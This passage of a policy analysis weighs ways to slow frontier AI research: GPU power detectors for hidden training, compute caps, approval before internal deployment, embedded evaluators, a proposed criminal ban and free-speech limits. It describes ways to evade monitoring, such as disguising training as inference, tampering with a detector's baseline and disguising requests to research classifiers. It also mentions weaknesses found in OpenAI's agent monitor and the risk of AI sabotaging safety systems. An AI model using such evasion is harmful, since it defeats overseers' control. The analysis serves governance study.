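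Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise against a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but did much worse on the fourth until they added a second test. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a company that escaped detection would still get less research done.

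In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on work the company had declared, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. On one H200 running a very small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods of hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

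At that rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour from a data centre with a detector on each of its 100,000 chips. They would have to combine the signals, and nobody has yet shown how well that works at this scale.

The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If inspectors leave out something legitimate, constant false alarms alert them to the mistake. But if the company slips some training into the recording, the detector may treat later training as normal, and the inspectors get no warning. Kimpson suggests testing the detector on known training, though this does not expose every kind of tampering.

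A single power meter for a whole facility would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise in the paper. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute.

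These results come from simulated data centres. Every simulated facility, including the innocent ones, ran small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The simulation therefore tested whether a meter can find one dominant training run. A laboratory that filled its chips with hundreds of small experiments might look much like an innocent facility.

Even if training could be detected perfectly, a cap that restricts training but not inference would let an agent go on writing research code, since that work is inference. It would also stop a hospital from adapting a finished model to its own records, which is training but does not advance frontier AI.

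To catch the agent, inspectors would need to know what the model is working on. Scher suggests programs that read the inputs and outputs of inference and flag forbidden research. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 already do something similar. Scher thinks adding AI research to such a filter is fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that it covers every chip is hard. People can also disguise their requests.

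A government could avoid some of this by separating the chips physically. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies host part of the capacity that serves OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that the laboratories may not be able to reassign it to research. A law could extend this arrangement by limiting how many chips a laboratory controls and leaving separate companies to serve its models. Inspectors could count chips more easily than interpret electrical signals. But the laboratory could still buy inference from the cloud company and use it for its agents, so the law would also have to limit those purchases.

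Someone also has to decide what an alarm means. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on a different treaty proposal, points out that unusual chip use could be a bookkeeping mistake or a sign of a secret project. Two governments that distrust each other may interpret the same reading differently.

Scher concludes that verifying chip use still needs significant research before governments can rely on it. The 2026 tests support that judgement. They suggest that a frontier training run in a known facility would be difficult to hide, but they offer little help in detecting small experiments or research by agents.

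### Better algorithms and the compute to find them

Any limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Erdil and Barnett estimate recent software progress at a factor of three to four per year.

If progress is threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could, in about 4.2 years, produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ today. At fourfold progress, this would take 3.3 years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to shrink. After three years of threefold progress, 16 H100s could do what 432 can do today, so a 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip to have the same effect.

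Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Another discovery of that size could undermine a cap before governments had time to lower it.

Better algorithms also shorten the delay a chip tax causes. If each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms make it three times as effective, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, the companies would need about three months to make up for losing half their chips.

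The usual reply is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, which found that about half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s or equivalent computing power. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost around $250,000, so a university department or a small company could afford them and could probably hide them.

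That finding counts innovations without weighing how much each one contributed. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different gains at different model sizes, so laboratories still have to test them in large models. A cap would probably let researchers keep having ideas but make it hard to learn which ones improve a frontier model.

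This reply matters most for a lasting cap. If governments froze the size of training runs and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold. A year's progress at the old rate would then take about two and a half years, or about five if the lack of chips also halved the pace of algorithmic progress. A freeze could therefore slow AI progress far more than a single tax, but would not stop it.

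More capable research agents could also make a cap easier to evade. Scher warns that once AI can do the research itself, a secret project would need chips but hardly any human experts. Recruiting experts is one of the things most likely to expose such a project today.

### Whether to restrict research as well

Because algorithms can compensate for a lack of chips, MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade the monitoring. Companies could use only approved methods in training runs above 10²² operations. An unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research elsewhere. Scher guesses that such a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

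The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, published another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. It describes a future in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate AI together, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls its "linchpin". The agreement would give each country time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other would race ahead.

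In this scenario, countries keep building data centres, and most AI progress comes from more compute while regulators deliberately hold back better algorithms. Laboratories have to publish their research ideas, which would make dangerous lines of work easier to notice.

One critic in the discussion of the plan thought publication would have the opposite effect, because researchers have often made progress by using ideas that others shared freely. The critic wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear weapons designs. Kokotajlo's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

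Another participant proposed a variant called "Plan A*", under which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithmic research continue. The participant thought that in many cases this alone would provide an extra 15 to 30 years. The estimate is informal and assumes that research slows greatly when chips are scarce. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, each chip would be about 14 million times as effective after 15 years.

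The argument for Plan A* is mostly practical. An inspector can count chips and visit factories, but has to understand a new training method to know whether it breaks the rules. By the time regulators in several countries agree that a method is dangerous, other laboratories may already be using it. One critic of Plan A expected rules on training methods to slow algorithmic progress by no more than half, and had more confidence in governments' ability to control chip factories. But a limit on chips would also take computing away from hospitals, law firms and everyone else who uses AI, while a limit on research could leave most of them with the models they already have.

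## Approval, inspection and reporting inside the laboratories

A government could regulate the research itself instead of chips. It could require permission before a training run, send inspectors into the laboratories or make companies report how much of their research is done by AI. Requiring permission delays a model directly, while inspections and reports slow research only if someone acts on what they reveal.

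### Permission before training or internal use

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, analyse what they call approval regulation, under which a company must show that a model is safe before it may continue. They consider three points at which a regulator could withhold permission: before training, before the company publishes the weights, and before it sells access.

Internal deployment is missing from that list. A laboratory with permission to train could use the finished model for its own research while the regulator was still deciding whether to allow sales. Under the rules for American nuclear reactors, which Mark and Scher offer as one precedent, a developer needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. An AI law could close the gap in the same way, by requiring one permit for training and another before staff start using the model.

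A training permit would slow research only if the company had to wait for it. A team that applied three months before its data and chips were ready would lose no time to a three-month review. A permit for internal use is harder to plan around, because the regulator needs a trained model to test. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview on February 24. If the model had needed a 60-day official review first, they would have worked with older models until late April. This would have set their research back by less than 60 days, since they would have kept working, but nobody can say how much less.

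The law would also have to define which changes to a model need a new permit, since no regulator could review every version if a company updated its model as often as Cursor does.

No American agency has the power to run such a scheme, and Mark and Scher think Congress would have to grant it explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a climate rule for power plants because Congress had not clearly authorised a change of that economic importance. Since a 2024 decision, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of their own powers.

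Even with that authority, an agency would be slow to write its rules. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final text. The agency also needs separate approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies or people. The steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 268 days (their own total of 208 leaves out the last review). Companies replace their models so quickly that a safety test designed for one generation could become mandatory when the next is already on sale. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps.

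### Who could judge the research

If developers had to send their code to a government office before running it, the office would need staff who could tell dangerous code from harmless code, and sceptics ask how it would find them. The 20 or so improvements that Karpathy's agent found made a small language model cheaper to train. A student or a frontier laboratory could use them, and an official reading the code could not tell which of the two it was for. The danger depends much more on the size and capabilities of the model trained with the code than on the code itself.

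The government could instead forbid certain research and prosecute offenders, much as securities regulators pursue fraud. The sceptics expect this to catch mostly what people do in public. They cite George Hotz, an engineer who built self-driving technology, and say the US road safety agency knew to send him a warning only because he had posted videos of his work. A frontier laboratory keeps some of its training methods unpublished, and it could describe work on general AI as work on a narrow tool.

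These are good reasons not to review code line by line, but a regulator could review companies and their largest training runs instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. A few dozen specialists could get to know that many companies quite well, and competitors would have a reason to report each other. This oversight would still miss small experiments, where many useful ideas start.

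Supporters of inspection often cite nuclear power and medicines. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks both comparisons fail (*Regulating AI Development*, 2026). He writes that nuclear inspectors have large plants to visit and rare materials to track, yet Iraq, North Korea and Libya still evaded them for a time. A model's weights can cross the world in seconds. He adds that training a mid-sized model on rented chips looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather, and that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory.

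Koonin overstates this for frontier models. In the 2026 tests on single chips, detectors distinguished training from other work with high accuracy, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, far too many to fit in a bedroom. His argument is stronger for copied weights, small experiments and countries that refuse to admit inspectors.

He objects to the comparison with medicines because a drug regulator approves a single product with a known chemical composition. A drug also stays the same throughout its trials, while a company can change a model every week and customers can use it for almost anything. The comparison is still useful for internal deployment, because drug developers deal with the regulator in stages, from laboratory work through human trials to monitoring after sale. Staff use of a new model is a little like a human trial, since at Anthropic it revealed problems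 that earlier tests had missed.

Requiring approval before internal use could delay later models as well as the one under review, because a model awaiting approval can't help build its successor. A delay in drug trials, by contrast, holds back only the drug being tested, since chemists don't use it to invent the next one. This difference makes approval before internal use one of the more powerful options for people who want to slow frontier research, and gives companies their main reason to oppose it.

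### Outside evaluators with desks in the laboratory

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of advanced models in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12. Such embedded evaluators see models and documents that outsiders normally do not.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed them where they affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

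Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, and Apollo Research has published the terms of its agreement.

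| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| People | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
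| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessments, without a company veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose what | Only in narrow categories, and METR may say whether they were justified | On request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The differences matter because an evaluator who can't publish a finding has little influence once the company disagrees. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may report that OpenAI declined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because the evaluators do not have employee-level access.

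None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run. CNA notes that laboratories, experts and the Trump administration have promoted outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer "without slowing its development". Outside evaluation could still slow research indirectly, if a company decided to pause because of a finding or had to take engineers off other work to fix a fault.

Evaluators can also provide evidence on the pace of progress. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This acceleration is much larger than OpenAI's capability index suggests, and it is the best outside evidence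 so far that laboratories can speed up their own progress. However, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which agents do better than open-ended ones.

A handful of visitors may not be able to see much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that a bank gets teams of them. His firm works in AI security, so he has an interest in more auditing, but it is hard to dispute that six people are too few to audit a company that runs thousands of experiments.

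Another problem is that Anthropic has financial ties to the consulting firm Accenture, which it also named as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business, a standard Accenture does not meet.

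Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

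All of these arrangements are voluntary. So is the White House Accord that President Trump presented on September 29, which encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord, which shows how much freedom the companies have to decide what counts as compliance. A company that disliked its evaluators' conclusions could let the contract expire.

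### Reports on automation and rules for whole companies

A law could require every laboratory to report how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some such figures, but each chooses its own measures and can stop publishing at any time. A common definition would let officials compare companies and see whether automation was speeding up.

Koonin proposes a broader version, in which American laboratories would have to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and a designated government body could read them in confidence. He prefers this to approval before release, but his scheme would go beyond reporting, because he also wants officials to be able to demand safety measures before a problem becomes a public crisis. He warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", which is a real risk when the company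 writes the documents and officials lack the skill to challenge them.

Reports could trigger rules that slow research, though they would not slow it on their own. For example, a legislature might require approval for internal deployment once AI leads half of a company's research. The company would then have a strong reason to report a figure just below half. Anthropic's index relies on Anthropic's own models to rate the work, so a regulator would need independent raters with access to the same records. Embedded evaluators could fill that role.

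Ball and Ramakrishnan focus more on whom a law should cover than on what it should require. They want the rules to apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development or on computing. They mainly object to thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. As computing gets cheaper, such a threshold covers more models that are far from the frontier. It also misses abilities that come from the surrounding software or from running a model for longer.

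For internal research, this approach has a clear advantage over rules triggered by release. A company that sells nothing and keeps its best model for its own staff would be covered from the day its spending passed the limit. The law could then deal with matters such as how the company protects its secret methods and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems, which are not properties of any model.

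A spending limit also has gaps. A company that copies the leaders cheaply could stay below it. Companies also have some freedom in what they book as research, since the same chips serve customers and run experiments. A limit on total computing costs would be harder to avoid, but it would also apply to firms that only run models built by others.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the covered companies would have to do, so their proposal could slow research a great deal or not at all. They also dispute the idea that rules on use don't affect developers. If compliance costs discourage a hospital or a bank from adopting AI, the developer loses customers, and the rule burdens model development too. This fits the view that research depends on sales, though Anthropic's reserves suggest that the effect on a rich laboratory would be slow.

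### Sanders and Casar's criminal ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further than any permit by banning the development and deployment of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

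According to Reason's article, which opposes the bill, it would ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Most AI laws that cover internal use require companies to assess it, while this bill would forbid it for any model with that capacity.

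It is hard to decide when a model is capable enough for the ban to apply. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the ban would cover models that companies already use and sell, and customers would lose them too. Casar has cited the bill as a template for a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the bill never defines that term. It would punish recklessness as well as intent. A researcher who faced prison for recklessly building an automated researcher might prefer not to measure how close a model was to becoming one, and outsiders would then learn less than they do now.

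If a government could enforce the ban, it would slow frontier research more than any other measure in this section. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. A narrower bill could leave existing products alone, but it would still have to define when helpful coding agents become an automated research department.

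Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Sanders also quoted a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies, apparently the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI's abilities might start to improve so fast that people could no longer understand or control the new systems, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The warning is about development rather than sales, so the signatories evidently think the pace depends on their own work. Signing the letter does not mean they all want a criminal ban, and it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

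### Code, publications and free speech

American rules on research face a free-speech objection under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, because researchers write code and papers partly to explain ideas to each other. Rules on chips mostly avoid this objection.

The main case on code concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that the licence rule stopped him from teaching and publishing his work, and a federal court agreed that his code was speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. Their ruling doesn't bind courts today, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether code is speech.

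Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the programs that train a model, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect the weights, because nobody uses billions of numbers to tell a colleague something. That seems right about the weights, though a company could reply that it needs them to produce its model's answers, and Mark and Scher think courts would protect text that people create with a model.

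They expect rules on approving models to survive even if courts treat AI as speech. A licence requirement is a prior restraint, meaning the government steps in before anyone has spoken. Courts allow this if the criteria are clear, decisions come quickly, applicants can go to a judge and the government has to justify each refusal. They have also upheld rules aimed at what software does rather than what it expresses, such as a requirement that sellers of a stock-trading program register with a regulator.

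A safety test that looks for instructions on making a bioweapon may count as a rule about content, which courts would uphold only if the government showed that it was narrow and served a compelling purpose. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a future danger can be enough, at least for something as concrete as biological weapons. Judges may find the loss of control over AI too abstract.

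Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret military study. To win such a case, it has to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 it did persuade a judge to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The government had physical evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, but it has nothing comparable for superintelligence. Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket bans on research and think secrecy rules would have a chance only if confined to specific and severe dangers. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons research secret from the moment someone does it, even in a private laboratory.

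Secrecy would also do little to slow the leading laboratories, which already keep their best methods to themselves. It mainly holds back people who would have learned from published research. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. If AI secrecy worked that well, it would widen the leader's advantage, much as a ban on releases might.

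Most of Mark and Scher's discussion of licensing concerns the release of models. A rule that only stopped a company's staff from running a new model would not stop anyone from publishing, so the free-speech objection to it looks weaker, though no court has decided such a case. The company would still be entitled to a fair procedure. Courts normally require a hearing before the state takes away a licence, but they let officials act first in an emergency, such as when food has spoiled and must be seized. On that reasoning, emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge.

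### The case against licensing

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects a licensing agency modelled on the one for medicines. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that a general-purpose technology creates too many kinds of risk for one agency to understand. He also thinks licensing would give the agency too much power over a fundamental technology, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would lobby it.

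The worry about breadth applies mainly to an agency that has to declare a model safe in general. A narrower agency could test for a few severe dangers and leave misdiagnoses and bad legal advice to existing regulators. Ball's own short list of the most serious risks includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that operate for long periods on their own. He wants companies to disclose these risks, government specialists to test for them and private organisations to check the companies' claims. This would need much of the same expertise as a licensing agency, but nobody would have the power to refuse approval.

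His point about power is harder to answer. An official who can block a training run can favour one company over another or punish one that has annoyed the president. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals to a judge would limit such abuse, and the First Amendment may require most of these safeguards anyway. But a judge hearing an appeal about an unreleased model will probably have to rely on experts from the agency or the company. Without licensing, the same decisions stay with a few chief executives, who answer to shareholders.

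Licensing could also delay safety research. People who study how to control frontier models need to train and run them, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as happened in the Claude agents' project on supervising stronger models. An exemption for safety work would help, as OpenAI showed in August when it moved such work to its secure systems first. But the exemption would be open to abuse, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and research assistant. A regulator would have to decide which experiments qualify, so it would again need staff who understand the research.

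Koonin's strongest argument is that laboratories could avoid American rules by operating abroad. Banks accept supervision because they can't operate without a charter and access to the central bank, while a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move. Moving would be harder than he implies, since the United States also controls who can buy the most advanced chips in much of the world, but he is right that American rules can't bind foreign laboratories. MIRI's researchers estimated the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months. If they are right, the United States could slow frontier development by itself for about that long. After that, the pace would depend on whether China had agreed to similar rules.
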